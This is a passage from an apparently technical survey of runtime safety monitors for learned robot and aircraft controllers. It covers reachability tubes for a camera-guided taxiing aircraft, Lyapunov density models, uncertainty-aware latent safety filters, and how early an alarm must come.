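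The hardest test changed the aerodynamics, limited the throttle, added noise and delay, and moved the target airspeed during the flight. The controller met the specification in 12 of 20 runs on its own, 15 with a simple limit on throttle changes, and 19 with the conformal filter. The conformal filter's improvement over the unfiltered controller is large, but its four-run lead over the simple limit could be due to chance. The specification required accurate airspeed in the last five seconds, so the test measured performance more than safety.

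The stated coverage does not apply to this test, because Beirami and Islam calibrated the margin on flights under normal conditions, with the learned controller flying alone. Once the filter changes the throttle, the aircraft follows different trajectories, so the forecaster's errors may no longer match the calibration errors even in normal conditions.

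## Computing which states lead to failure

Forecasting monitors predict a few steps ahead from the system's current state. Engineers who know the controller and the dynamics can instead compute the outcome for every state in advance and store the results. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a standard method for this. It computes the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which the system enters a failure state within time T under a given controller.

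The method starts from the signed distance l(x) between a state x and the failure set, which is positive outside the set and negative inside it. For the taxiing aircraft and its 10-metre limit, l(x) = 10 − |p|. The value function is the smallest signed distance along the trajectory that starts from x at time t:

V(x, t) = min l(x(τ)), over all times τ from t to T

V is the robustness value of "always on the runway" for the trajectory the controller actually produces. The tube contains every starting state where V is zero or less.

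### Working backwards from the time limit

Computing V directly would mean simulating a trajectory from every state. Working backwards is cheaper. With no time left, V equals l. With k steps left, the worst moment is either now or later, so

V(x, k) = min( l(x), V(next state, k − 1) )

Suppose the aircraft can be in only six positions, measured in metres from the centreline. When the aircraft is on the left, the controller steers it back towards the centreline, but on the right a painted marking causes the controller to steer it further out.

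| | −8 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next position | −4 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| V with no steps left (signed distance) | 2 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 2 | −2 |
| V with one step left | 2 | 6 | 10 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| V with two steps left | 2 | 6 | 10 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

With one step left, the value at 4 is the smaller of 6 (its own signed distance) and 2 (the previous value at 8). With two steps left, the value at 8 has already dropped to −2, so the value at 4 drops to −2 too. Further steps change nothing. The tube therefore contains 4, 8 and 12. An aircraft at −8 is safe although it is 2 metres from the edge, while one at 4 is 6 metres from the edge and will leave the runway.

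In continuous time, the same rule becomes a differential equation:

min{ ∂V/∂t + ∇V · f(x, π(x)), l(x) − V } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x)

Here π is the controller and f gives the rate of change of the state. The first term, the rate at which V changes along the trajectory, is zero while the worst moment is still to come. The second term is zero when the current moment is the worst.

Much of the reachability literature is about a different tube, the set of states from which no controller could avoid failure. The same recursion computes it, using the best available action at each step instead of the present controller's action. If the aircraft in the example could steer back from 4 and 8, this tube would contain only 12. An alarm is most useful at 4 and 8, because the present controller will fail from those states but another controller could still avoid failure.

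### The tube of the taxiing aircraft

Solving the equation requires the controller's action in each state. The taxiing aircraft's controller acts on a camera image, and there is no formula for the image in a given state. Chakraborty and Bansal therefore solved the equation on a grid, which requires the action only at the grid points. Their grid had 101 values each for the distance from the centreline, the position along a 150-metre stretch of runway and the heading. At each of the roughly one million points, they rendered the camera image in the X-Plane flight simulator, passed it through the network and recorded the steering command.

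This took about 6.5 hours, mostly for rendering images and running the network. Simulating a separate trajectory from every grid point would take an estimated 67.5 days, because each trajectory needs its own series of images. Random simulation was also a slow way to find rare failures, taking an average of 145 runs to find one case of the network mistaking the side marking for the centreline.

To separate vision failures from other failures, they computed a second tube for an imaginary network that always estimates the state perfectly. Even this tube contained some states near the edge, where the steering formula could not turn the aircraft in time. The real network's tube contained all of these states plus others that led to failure because of vision errors. It was also larger on the right of the centreline, where the wing-mounted camera has a poorer view of the runway.

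Chakraborty and Bansal then tested whether the marking caused the morning failure described earlier. When they covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied successfully from the same starting state. In night images, the network's position error fell as they dimmed the marking.

### Training a monitor on the tube

Checking whether the aircraft is in the tube requires knowing its state, and the only estimate of that state comes from the network that may be wrong. Computing a new tube also requires a simulated model of the airport. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023) therefore uses tubes to train a monitor that needs only the camera image.

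The researchers computed 12 tubes with a time limit of 8 seconds, one for each combination of three airports, two times of day (9 am and 9 pm) and two kinds of weather (clear and overcast). For each tube they drew 20,000 random states and rendered their images, which gave 240,000 images. An image was labelled unsafe if its state was inside the tube, so nobody had to label images by hand. The labels depended on where the aircraft would end up, not on how strange the image looked. They then trained an image classifier to predict the labels.

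They tested it at 5 pm, a time missing from the training data, and at two new airports. The ranges below cover both kinds of weather.

| Airport | In training data | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant County | Yes | 91.5–92.2% | 95.9–97.0% |
| Atlanta | Yes | 95.9–97.4% | 98.0–98.2% |
| Eielson | Yes | 93.2–93.7% | 97.7–98.0% |
| Newark | No | 94.2–96.3% | 96.3–96.7% |
| San Francisco | No | 90.3–90.6% | 89.7–90.6% |

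The classifier therefore missed between 2.6 and 9.7 per cent of unsafe images. Its false-alarm rate also seems to have been low. In one test case at Grant County, about a quarter of the states were in the tube. If the same share applies to the first figures in the table's Grant County row, the classifier flagged roughly 3 per cent of safe images as unsafe.

These rates apply to states spread evenly over the grid. Aircraft taxiing normally stay mostly near the centre, so the rates in use could be quite different. The new time of day was also a fairly easy test. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, later found that Grant County's evening tube is similar to its morning one, despite the aircraft's shadow on the runway. The two new airports are a better test of generalisation, and the results there were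 mixed.

The classifier detected some specific causes of failure. It flagged images taken close to the runway's edge and images with the markings that the steering network confuses with the centreline. It also flagged a view by day but not at night, when the runway lights helped the network find its position and so kept the aircraft on the runway. In the earlier study, the researchers had to find such patterns by inspecting failures themselves.

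### Estimation errors and system failures

Gupta and colleagues also tried labelling an image as unsafe whenever the network's estimation error passed a threshold. When they compared these labels with the tube, the two disagreed in two regions. In one, the error was large but the aircraft stayed on the runway, and in the other, the error was small but the aircraft later left it. Changing the threshold did not remove the mismatch.

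The first region fits the earlier account of feedback, and Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that the rest of the controller compensated for the network's errors along the way. Failures in the second region may occur because the error grows as the aircraft moves, because the aircraft has too little margin for even a small error, or because the steering formula fails even with perfect estimates. A monitor that measures the error at one moment cannot detect any of these causes.

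The researchers next tried an ensemble of five networks and labelled an image as unsafe if their estimates varied too much. In one corner of the state space, all five networks gave similar but wrong estimates, so the ensemble missed real failures. Near the centre, the estimates varied too much in states where the aircraft was safe, which caused false alarms. Networks that learn from the same data can share the same errors, and disagreement between them is not directly related to how much room the aircraft has left.

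The 2024 study also tested SCOD, which is closer to a novelty score. SCOD measures how a network's output on an input would respond to small changes in the network's weights, and flags the input if this response is unlike those seen in training. It looked more promising than the estimation errors or the ensemble, but still represented the failures poorly, particularly in the left half of the state space. The study compares the methods using maps of the state space and gives no miss rates or false-alarm rates, so the results don't show how much worse SCOD would be as a monitor than the tube-trained classifier.

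### Slowing down after an alarm

Gupta and colleagues paired the classifier with a simple fallback that slows the aircraft by 0.01 metres per second for every flagged image. In one test case at Grant County, this cut the tube's share of the state space from 25.75 to 18.24 per cent. The grid extended to 11 metres on each side, so about 9 per cent of its positions were off the runway to begin with. If the shares refer to the whole grid, the fallback removed almost half of the failures that began on the runway.

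The benefit would probably be smaller on a real aircraft. With the classifier, the system processed 25 images per second, so even continuous alarms would reduce the speed by only 2 metres per second in 8 seconds. A full stop from 5 metres per second would take 20 seconds and 50 metres. Some of the apparent gain may therefore come from aircraft that would leave the runway after the 8-second limit.

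The other reason is the equation for turning. In the dynamics that Katz and colleagues used, the turning rate is proportional to speed. Gupta and colleagues' equation gives the same turning rate at 5 metres per second but does not reduce it as the aircraft slows. When their aircraft slows, it can therefore turn more tightly than a wheeled aircraft with the same steering angle.

### A neural version of the tube

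Each additional variable multiplies the number of grid points. At 101 points per variable and the speed of the original study, four variables would take about 27 days and five would take over seven years. Chakraborty and Bansal analysed an indoor robot with five variables, but they used only 21 or 51 points for each, which still came to 24 million points and 6.5 days of computing. A coarse grid can blur the boundary between safe and unsafe states, but the results still showed that the robot tried to drive through gaps that were too narrow and through a glass door.

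In the 2024 study, Chakraborty and colleagues replaced the grid with DeepReach, a method that represents V as a neural network. They trained the network by picking states and times at random, measuring how far it was from satisfying the differential equation there, and adjusting the weights to reduce that error. The network also takes the time of day and the cloud cover as inputs, so a single model covers six combinations of conditions at an airport. They called the result a neural reachable tube.

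The main failures matched those found on the grid, including the confusing marking by day and the invisible centreline at night. Cloud made little difference, probably because the steering network averages neighbouring pixels before it estimates the state. DeepReach took about 15 hours, compared with 19 for a grid. Training took only two of those hours, and most of the rest went on rendering images and running the steering network, both of which it still requires. One model for all five airports did not train stably, so each airport needed its own.

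The researchers also used failures from the tube to retrain the steering network. This reduced the tube's volume by 20 per cent, and the network's estimation error fell by 10 per cent over 125 random trajectories at Atlanta. However, some states became less safe, and the retrained network still failed in situations missing from the new data, such as a second runway merging from the right. With the same slowing fallback, the new monitor reduced the tube's share from 25.75 to 14.83 per cent. This may not be directly comparable with the earlier 18.24 per cent, because the labels, the classifier's threshold and the range of positions had changed.

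### A guarantee on missed failures

Chakraborty and colleagues set their classifier's threshold to limit misses, whereas the conformal thresholds for robot policies limited only false alarms. They calibrated it on unsafe images alone, so that at least 99.5 per cent of new unsafe images should raise an alarm, provided that these resemble the calibration images. The simulator made this possible by supplying thousands of unsafe images without putting an aircraft at risk. The resulting monitor is very cautious and raises an alarm whenever the classifier gives a failure probability of about 2 per cent or more.

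The guarantee did not fully carry over to the evening tests and the new airports. Average recall was 99.2 per cent, up from 98.0 with the usual threshold of 50 per cent. At Newark in clear weather, recall was 98.1 per cent, so the monitor missed nearly four times as many unsafe images as intended. At San Francisco, recall was 99.9 per cent but accuracy fell to between 70 and 72 per cent, and nearly all the errors were false alarms.

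Adding images from the test conditions to the calibration set raised average recall to the intended 99.5 per cent, but reduced accuracy at San Francisco to between 65 and 67 per cent. Using the monitor at a new airport would first require labelled images from that airport, which means computing another tube.

The guarantee also depends on the labels being correct. If the neural tube wrongly marks a dangerous state as safe, the image from that state never enters the set of unsafe images, so missing it does not count as an error. The labels depend on the X-Plane simulator too, which the researchers assume reproduces visual conditions accurately. They note that collecting the same data with real aircraft would be costly and sometimes impractical.

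### What the trained monitor misses

Most of the classifier's errors were near the boundary of the tube. In one pair of nearly identical test images, one state was inside the tube and the other was just outside, and the classifier got both wrong. Such errors are partly due to yes-or-no labels. Two neighbouring states may have values of 0.1 and −0.1, yet training treats them as opposites. A monitor trained to predict V itself could report that both are close to the boundary. Gupta and colleagues suggest another improvement, which is to use the recent sequence of images instead of only the latest one.

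The other kind of miss is harder to fix. One test runway had yellow lines that caused errors in the steering network and led to failures. The classifier, which had no runways with yellow lines in its training data, did not predict these failures well. It is also a learned model, so it has its own out-of-distribution problem. Training on outcomes allowed it to identify which familiar features are dangerous, but not whether an unfamiliar one is.

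A novelty score could help check the monitor. It might show that yellow lines were absent from the monitor's training data, in which case the absence of an alarm would not be good evidence of safety. But it would probably also flag harmless yellow lines, bringing back the earlier problem with false alarms. Gupta and colleagues instead recommend updating the classifier as new failures are found, which does not help with failures that nobody has found yet.

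### Bounding the error instead of rendering every image

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) analyses the taxiing aircraft without rendering an image for each grid point. It assumes only that the network's errors stay within fixed limits, and computes the tube for the worst case, in which the errors can change at every moment and always push the aircraft in the most harmful direction. Each tube took at most two seconds to compute.

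They set the limits using the network's errors on simulated runway images. For limits that covered up to 99.68 per cent of those errors, they proved that an aircraft starting on the centreline and pointing straight ahead would stay on the runway for 20 seconds. When the limits covered 99.7 per cent, the worst errors within them could drive the aircraft off the runway. The method can also help engineers choose a better controller, since other settings of the steering formula remained safe at 99.7 per cent.

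The proof does not cover a run in which even one error exceeds the limits. At 25 images per second, a 20-second run has 500 images, and limits that cover 99.68 per cent of errors would be exceeded in one or two of them on average. Large errors may come in a row, for example when the aircraft approaches a confusing marking. The method also cannot detect when nightfall or a new airport has made the errors larger. But real errors rarely push in the worst direction all the time, so many states in this tube may be safe in practice.

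Lin, Pinto and Bansal also analysed a simulated rover whose position error grows while it drives in the dark. For comparison, they simulated 10,000 trajectories from each grid state with random errors. This still missed many unsafe states, because random errors seldom combine in the most harmful way.

Another approach replaces the simulator with a learned model of what the camera would see. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) applies this to the taxiing aircraft and to a system that estimates a distance from camera frames. The result then depends on how closely the model reproduces real images.

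### Larger systems

Grid methods are accurate for small systems, but *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) puts their practical limit at fewer than six variables. DeepReach can handle larger systems, but *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) reports that it needs a lot of data and struggles particularly with complex, high-dimensional dynamics. Reinforcement learning can also be used to learn V, but each value then depends on an estimate of the next one. *λ-Reachability* (2026), which concerns humanoid robots, explains that errors can spread from step to step, and it addresses this by combining estimates made over different numbers of future steps.

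*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) reports results for systems with up to 80 variables. The method learns the best-control tube under worst-case disturbances. Like the small example above, it works backwards from the time limit, but in blocks of time, and it trains a separate network for each block. To find a good action, it tries the largest and smallest setting of each control and compares the values of the resulting states.

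The structure of the 80-variable system makes the exact answer computable, so the researchers could check the result. The method accepted about 2 per cent of the states it should have rejected. For a quadrotor with 13 variables, they had no exact answer and used a statistical test instead. The network classed 3.73 per cent of states as safe, and the test certified almost all of these (3.65 per cent of all states), with a failure rate of at most 1 per cent. The test certified no states for the two competing methods. The safe share is small mainly because gravity makes most random starting states unrecoverable.

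Feng and colleagues also trained a value function for a small racing car. The function takes an overhead map image of 128 by 128 pixels, the car's speed and other measurements as input. They used it to correct the actions of a poorly tuned controller in simulation. The corrected controller had no crashes in 50 trials, whereas the uncorrected one crashed in 56 per cent of trials on training tracks and 48 per cent on new ones. A physical car using the correction completed ten laps of an unfamiliar track without a collision, whereas the uncorrected controller had three collisions in its first lap.

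The racing results show that learned reachability can work with image-sized inputs and on new tracks. But the physical car's overhead image came from a map made on a slow warm-up lap and an external motion-capture system that located the car precisely, so the experiment did not test the kind of perception error that sends the taxiing aircraft off the runway. Unlike Gupta and colleagues' monitor, a best-control tube also does not show whether the current controller will cause a crash.

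## Keeping future motion close to the training data

The tubes in the previous section came from known equations of motion and a flight simulator, but many robots have neither. For example, there is no convenient formula for how a tower of wooden blocks shifts when a gripper pulls one out, so the only forecasts come from a model fitted to recordings. The case for using likelihood as a safety signal is strongest in situations like this.

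### Why a forecast needs data behind it

Engineers judge a forecaster by its errors on held-out recordings, which are good evidence only about similar situations. When a robot is in a situation unlike the recorded ones, there are no grounds for trusting the forecast or a safety monitor built on it. The monitor's error margin doesn't help, because it comes from the same kind of recordings.

A planner makes this worse because it searches for actions with good forecasts, and some of the best forecasts are mistakes. *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (Kang, 2022) describes this as exploiting the model's inaccuracies. Suppose a model wrongly rates one action in 500 as the best available. Its average error may be tiny, but a planner that samples 1,024 actions and takes the top-rated one will pick a wrongly rated action about 87 per cent of the time.

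Low density therefore indicates missing evidence rather than evidence of danger. Kang, Gradu and colleagues acknowledge in *Lyapunov Density Models* (2022) that high density doesn't prove accuracy either, but they use it because it is a simple condition that makes accurate predictions more likely.

### Well-covered states that lead out of the data

Refusing low-density actions is not enough to keep a controller close to its training data, because an action can be common in the data and still lead to a state where every further action is rare. Kang compares this to a drone that checks only its next step for obstacles. The drone flies straight while the next step is clear, and by the time a tree is one step away, it is too late to turn.

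An example is a robot with three possible states: the top of an icy slope, the slope itself and a frozen pond below. At the top, the robot can wait or slide. On the slope it can't stop, so it slides on to the pond, where it stays. Many of the training recordings begin on the slope, and nearly all end when the robot reaches the pond. The top accounts for 40 per cent of the data, the slope for 59 per cent and the pond for 1 per cent.

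A robot at the top that prefers the next state with the densest training data will choose the slope. A rule that refuses any action with less than 10 per cent of the data also allows this choice. One step later, the robot can no longer avoid the pond, about which the model has learned almost nothing.

### The Lyapunov density model

Kang and colleagues fix this by scoring each action by the worst density that the system will have to meet afterwards. Let P(s, a) be the density of the training data at state s and action a, and let E(s, a) = −log P(s, a), so that a high E means rare. The Lyapunov density model, or LDM, is the function

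G(s, a) = max( E(s, a), min over a′ of G(s′, a′) )

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action taken there. G is the highest E on the whole future trajectory if the system does its best to stay near the data. The recursion has the same form as the one for the best-control value function in the previous section, with rarity in place of distance from failure.

To compute G, start with G = E and apply the formula repeatedly. For the icy slope, with natural logarithms:

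| State and action | Share of data | E | G after one update | G after two updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top, wait | 0.15 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| Top, slide | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 4.61 |
| Slope, slide | 0.59 | 0.53 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| Pond, stay | 0.01 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 4.61 |

The pond's high value spreads back one step per update, and after two updates the values stop changing. A threshold of 10 per cent corresponds to 2.30, so the LDM now allows only waiting at the top. The pond may be safe, but the LDM rules it out because the data there are too sparse to support a forecast.

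Kang and colleagues prove that planning further ahead with the ordinary density is not a general solution, because for any planning horizon there is a data set on which it fails. For a horizon of ten steps, their construction is a line of positions from −10 to 10. The system starts at 0 and earns a reward for moving right. Each recorded step to the left or right makes up 1/22 of the data, as does staying at −10. Position 10 also makes up 1/22 of the data, but this is spread over, say, 1,000 different actions, so each makes up only 1/22,000. The ten steps to the right are all well covered, so the planner takes the first. After that, the only recorded action at each position is another step right, until the system reaches 10, where every action is rare. A planner with the LDM constraint goes left and never has to use an action that makes up less than 1/22 of the data.

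### What the guarantee assumes

In use, the planner chooses the best action among those with G ≤ −log c, where c is the lowest acceptable density. Kang and colleagues prove that after any such action, at least one further action also meets this limit, so a controller that keeps choosing such actions never falls below density c. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics, a fully observed state and an exact G.

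In practice, engineers have to learn G from the same recordings. Kang and colleagues fitted a normalising flow to get E, then trained one network to represent G and another to find the action with the lowest G. Both networks can be wrong for inputs far from the data, which is where the constraint matters most. To limit these errors, they added a training term that pushes G up for actions missing from the recordings.

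They also derive a weaker guarantee for a learned LDM. It says that a sequence of actions exists for which, at step t,

log P ≥ γ⁻ᵗ log c − γ⁻ᵗRε exp(εₚ) / (c(1 − γ)) − εₚ

Here γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, ε is the error in fitting G, εₚ is the error in the density model, and R is the largest factor by which density can rise along any trajectory. Even with no errors, the guaranteed density after 100 steps is only about 3 in a million when γ = 0.99 and c = 0.01. With R = 10 and ε = 0.001, the middle term is at least 100, and the guaranteed density is practically zero. Under further conditions the discount can be dropped, but the bound still depends on the fitting error divided by c. The formula is more useful for showing which errors matter than for certifying a particular robot.

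Even an exact LDM doesn't include a safety specification. In the earlier driving example, many of the recorded drivers followed 10 metres behind the car in front when they needed 15. An LDM fitted to those recordings would classify 10 metres as normal and might rule out the safer but rarer 15 metres.

### Tests on a hopper, a lander and a glucose controller

Kang and colleagues tested the constraint on three simulated tasks:

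- A one-legged hopper had to reach one of five positions. The data set had about 8.5 million transitions, and the state had 12 variables.
- A lunar lander had to land on one of two pads. It had about 1.65 million transitions and eight variables.
- An insulin controller had to keep a patient's blood glucose near 140. It had a million transitions and two variables.

Each planner used a learned model of the dynamics. The researchers used five random seeds to compare the LDM with a plain density constraint, a limit on the disagreement among five dynamics models, and no constraint. With the best threshold for each method, the LDM earned the highest reward on all three tasks, while the unconstrained planner rarely succeeded.

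With a loose threshold, the hopper exploited errors in the model and fell over. With a threshold at the middle of the data's range, it hopped to its target. At the strictest setting, it stayed near the data by standing still and so did not do the task.

Three features of the set-up favour the LDM. The planners looked only one step ahead, which gave the plain density constraint the shortest possible horizon. For the hopper and the lander, the researchers also manually assigned a very low density to states where a run had ended early, for example after a fall. The LDM therefore learned partly from failures, whereas the plain density constraint seems to have used the flow's unedited output. Finally, the researchers used the failure rate to measure departure from the data, reasoning that most of the data came from states without failures. The tests show that the LDM constraint can improve control,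 but they can't show how closely rarity and failure are related, because the researchers assumed that the two go together.

### Safety filters inside a learned world model

An LDM needs a density over states and actions, which is hard to fit when the state is a camera image. An alternative is a world model, which is a learned simulator. Its encoder compresses each image into a short vector called a latent, and its predictor gives the next latent for a chosen action. Engineers can then test actions in this simulator without moving the robot.

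A latent safety filter applies reachability to these imagined trajectories. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe the basic version, which they call LatentSafe. People label recorded moments as failures or not, and a classifier l(z) learns to give failed latents a negative number. Reinforcement learning then fits the value function

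V(z) = (1 − γ)l(z) + γ min( l(z), max over a of V(z′) )

where z′ is the predicted next latent. It also trains a safety policy that picks the action with the highest value. In operation, the filter predicts the latent that would follow the robot's intended action. If V there is above a small threshold, the robot goes ahead, and otherwise the safety policy takes over.

This lets engineers handle failures that are easy to recognise but hard to put into equations, such as a toppling tower. But V is only as accurate as the imagined trajectories. In one example from Seo and colleagues, a simulated car steers at constant speed, and the training data never show it entering a certain forbidden region. When the world model imagines the car driving in, the next imagined image shows it in a safe place elsewhere. The filter therefore learns that driving into the region is harmless.

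### Counting high uncertainty as a failure

Seo and colleagues' method, UNISafe, treats a prediction as a failure if the model has too little basis for it. They train an ensemble of five or ten small networks to predict the next latent. Each gives a bell curve, with a mean for its best guess and a width for the randomness it expects. The uncertainty score u is

u = entropy of the combined prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

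The value of u is zero when all the networks give the same curve, even if that curve is wide because the outcome is noisy. It reaches its maximum of log 5, about 1.61, when the five curves are equally narrow and lie far apart.

The score applies to a transition (a latent together with an action), not to the predicted latent alone. In the example of the imagined car, the latent after the impossible jump looks ordinary, so scoring that latent alone would not reveal the jump.

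The researchers set the threshold e by conformal prediction. For each of 30 held-out trajectories in the real-robot tests, they found the value of u that 10 per cent of its transitions exceeded, and they set e at the 28th smallest of these values. A new trajectory of the same kind then has at least a 90 per cent chance that no more than 10 per cent of its transitions exceed e. Like the thresholds calibrated on successful rollouts, this one limits false alarms in familiar conditions but gives no guarantee about how many failures it misses.

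Finally, they replace l(z) in the value function with the smaller of l(z) and κ(e − u), where κ is a positive constant. This minimum is negative if the classifier detects a failure or the uncertainty u exceeds the threshold e. Because V accounts for future states, the filter avoids latents from which every action leads to a failure or an unreliable prediction, much as the LDM avoids the icy slope.

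### Results in simulation

In the first test, the car's failure region was a part of the map that none of the 1,000 training trajectories had entered. Novelty and failure therefore coincided by design. The researchers compared the ensemble score with normalising flows fitted to the latents:

| Uncertainty score | Unsafe states missed | Safe states flagged | Runs that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
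| Ensemble disagreement | 5% | 7% | 97% |
| Density of latent and action | 12% | 2% | 77% |
| Density of latent alone | 44% | 1% | 64% |

The paper's table reports the density scores' errors as missed unsafe states, but its appendix describes them as false alarms. Only the table's version fits how the error figures change with stricter and looser thresholds. So even where novelty perfectly predicted failure, a likelihood score on the predicted latent missed almost half of the unsafe states.

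In a second test, the car had to avoid a round obstacle at the centre of the map. The training data contained 1,000 careful trajectories that steered round it and only 50 random ones, some of which ran into it. LatentSafe rated 30 per cent of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5 per cent for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starting positions, UNISafe kept the car safe in 82 per cent of runs and LatentSafe in 63 per cent. But over all starting positions, LatentSafe did slightly better, at 98 per cent against 97 per cent for UNISafe.

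A harder task required a simulated robot arm to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. These are the results from 1,000 random starts:

| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe with density | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |
| UNISafe with variance of predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
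| UNISafe with ensemble disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Ensemble disagreement led to the most successful attempts. The variance score, which doesn't distinguish noise from uncertainty due to limited data, had slightly fewer failures but left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished.

### Results on a real tower of blocks

For the hardware test, the researchers trained the filter on 720 recordings of a robot arm playing Jenga, 90 of which ended in failure. They then replayed 50 sequences of actions that had made the tower collapse. The tower fell in 8 per cent of the replays with UNISafe and 82 per cent with LatentSafe.

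This is a large difference on a real machine, and LatentSafe had a stricter value threshold to make the comparison fairer. But every replayed sequence was a known failure, so a filter that blocked every action would have scored perfectly. The figures therefore don't measure how often UNISafe would interrupt a good move. Seo and colleagues do report that a human operator could still tilt and pull blocks freely under the filter.

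They also changed the colour of the target block. The networks' disagreement stayed below the threshold and the robot carried on, whereas a likelihood score on pixels might well have raised an alarm. Larger visual changes pushed the disagreement over the threshold.

### Confident predictions that are wrong

Networks trained on the same recordings can share a mistake, as the five runway networks described earlier did. Cao and Bansal (2026) constructed an example in *When World Models Lie*. They trained a world model on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks in the ensemble disagreed little anywhere on the map, even inside the zone, where their predictions were wrong. In their example run, both LatentSafe and UNISafe hit an obstacle.

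Their own filter measures the error directly by comparing, at each step, the latent it predicted with the one it infers from the new camera image. Adaptive conformal prediction, which Lin and colleagues used for robustness values, turns the recent errors into a radius. The filter then searches all latents within that radius of the next prediction and uses the lowest V it finds. In the slippery zone, the errors grew, the radius widened, and the filter steered the car away in time. Cao and Bansal also report that the robots failed less often in simulated and hardware experiments and still completed their tasks.

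Like the margin in Lin and colleagues' monitor, the radius adapts only after errors have occurred, and its guarantee limits how often errors exceed the radius, not how often the car crashes. Cao and Bansal cap the radius using calibration trajectories to stop the search from reaching latents that make no physical sense. Even though the radius adapts, the guarantee assumes that new trajectories resemble the calibration trajectories. A slippery zone that is missing from the calibration data breaks this assumption.

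### Safe actions that the filters forbid

All these constraints can block behaviour that is safe but unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues ran into this problem in the obstacle test. A car that swerved round the obstacle could leave the mapped area, and leaving was safe but absent from the data. The uncertainty penalty would have applied to this successful manoeuvre, so they used the car's true position to switch the penalty off outside the area. A real robot would rarely have access to its true position.

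Keeping motion close to the training data can also leave more tasks unfinished. When a different policy controlled the arm in the block task, UNISafe cut failures from 44 to 15 per cent, but attempts that ran out of time rose from 4 to 28 per cent. Successes increased only from 52 to 57 per cent, so most of the prevented failures became unfinished attempts. This tradeoff is worthwhile if a failure injures someone, but not if the blocks just have to be restacked.

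Some refusals are unrelated to unfamiliar data. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, used a simulated ball in a maze with a randomly placed block. The camera images showed the block, but the world model's encoder had learned to predict the next latent and left out the block because that prediction didn't require it. A safe push and a push into the block could then have nearly the same latent, so a filter has to allow both or refuse both.

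They calibrated three filters so that each would accept about 2 per cent of unsafe actions:

| What the filter reads | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions accepted, block hazards only | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world model's latent | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| A latent trained jointly on prediction and safety labels | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| A separate latent trained only on safety labels | 16% | 3% | 72% |

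Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 per cent of the goals, but nearly half of all its runs ended in a collision. The separate encoder therefore prevented most of the collisions without reducing the share of goals reached. These filters did not penalise unfamiliar situations, and adding such a penalty at the same threshold could only increase the number of refusals. An uncertainty score computed from the first latent could not detect the block either. The results come from one simulated maze, and the calibration used random actions rather than the planner's.

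More data reduce the need for a novelty constraint. In the obstacle test, Seo and colleagues varied how many random trajectories they added to the 1,000 careful ones. Without any random trajectories, LatentSafe had a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent, no better than guessing, while UNISafe reached 84 per cent. With 500, both reached 97 per cent. In the larger data set, however, the car was inside the obstacle in 6.7 per cent of the recorded states. Collecting such data does no damage in simulation, but would require crashing a real car.

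## From an alarm to a safe response

The filters in the previous section replace a risky action with a safer one, which works only while a safer action exists. Every runtime monitor depends on the same condition. A correct alarm is still useless if it comes too late to prevent the failure or if the fallback controller causes a different accident.

### How early an alarm must come

Suppose a vehicle is heading for a stationary obstacle at speed v. The system takes r seconds to react to an alarm, and the brakes then slow the vehicle by b metres per second every second. To stop in time, it needs

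distance = vr + v²/(2b)

A vehicle moving at 10 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 5 m/s², travels 5 metres before the brakes act and another 10 before it stops, a total of 15 metres. If the monitor predicts the time of impact by assuming constant speed, the alarm must come at least 1.5 seconds before the predicted impact, because the vehicle would cover 15 metres in that time. In general, the minimum warning is r + v/(2b), where r is the reaction time, v is the speed and b is the braking deceleration.

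| Speed | Braking | Distance needed | Minimum warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 5 m/s² | 15 m | 1.5 s |
| 20 m/s | 5 m/s² | 50 m | 2.5 s |
| 10 m/s | 2 m/s² (slippery road) | 30 m | 3.0 s |

A late alarm can still reduce the harm, unless it comes in the last half-second before the predicted impact. If it comes 1.2 seconds before, the vehicle is 12 metres from the obstacle, brakes over the last 7 metres and hits it at about 5.5 metres per second instead of 10.

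*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a paper on learned controllers for mobile-phone networks, describes the same problem using three sets of states. The safe set contains every state that meets the specification. The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback can return the system to its target without leaving the safe set. The trigger set contains the states in which the monitor stays silent, and it must lie inside the recoverable set. According to the paper, engineers often confuse the safe set with the recoverable set. A monitor that waits until the system has left the recoverable set is "late by construction", even if the system is still safe.

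The linear system from earlier sections, x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t), is safe while |x| is below 1. Suppose the learned controller's actions can't exceed 0.05 in size and the fallback's can't exceed 0.08. The fallback can bring the system back only from deviations below 0.8, because larger ones grow by more than 0.08 per step without control. At 0.9 the system is still safe, but it passes 1 eight steps later even with the fallback at full strength.

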